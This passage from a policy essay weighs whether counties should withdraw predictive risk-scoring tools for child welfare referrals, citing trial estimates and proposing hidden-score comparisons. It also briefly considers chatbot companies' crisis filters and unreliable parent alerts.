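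If the estimate from the trial by Grimon and Mills is right, a similar county that withdrew a similar tool would see between three and four more injury admissions for every 100 children referred. Nobody would know which children these were, and news reports wouldn't link their injuries to the decision. The risk of these injuries is a strong reason to keep a tool that has evidence of benefit. That reason doesn't apply to a tool like the one in Illinois, which has no such evidence, because human decisions might be just as good without the tool.

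Child Welfare Monitor suspects that biased press coverage influenced Oregon's decision to withdraw its tool. The state could have answered both that suspicion and the tool's critics by publishing error rates with and without the tool. An agency can make this comparison possible if, from the start, it hides the score for a randomly chosen tenth of referrals. The comparison would be slow, since even Colorado's trial of 4,681 children left much uncertain, but it would measure how screening performs without the tool before the agency had to decide whether to withdraw it.

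Chatbot companies usually have no human screeners, so if a company turned off its crisis filter, nobody would be looking for teenagers in danger. A company whose alerts to parents prove unreliable should therefore stop the alerts but keep showing a crisis line.

After withdrawing a tool, a county could keep calculating scores for a year without showing them to screeners, and count how many high-scoring children the screeners missed. That would recreate New Zealand's problem of holding a list of children at risk and not acting on it. To avoid this, a supervisor could check the highest hidden scores each day, after the screeners have recorded their decisions, and reopen any case that looked dangerous.
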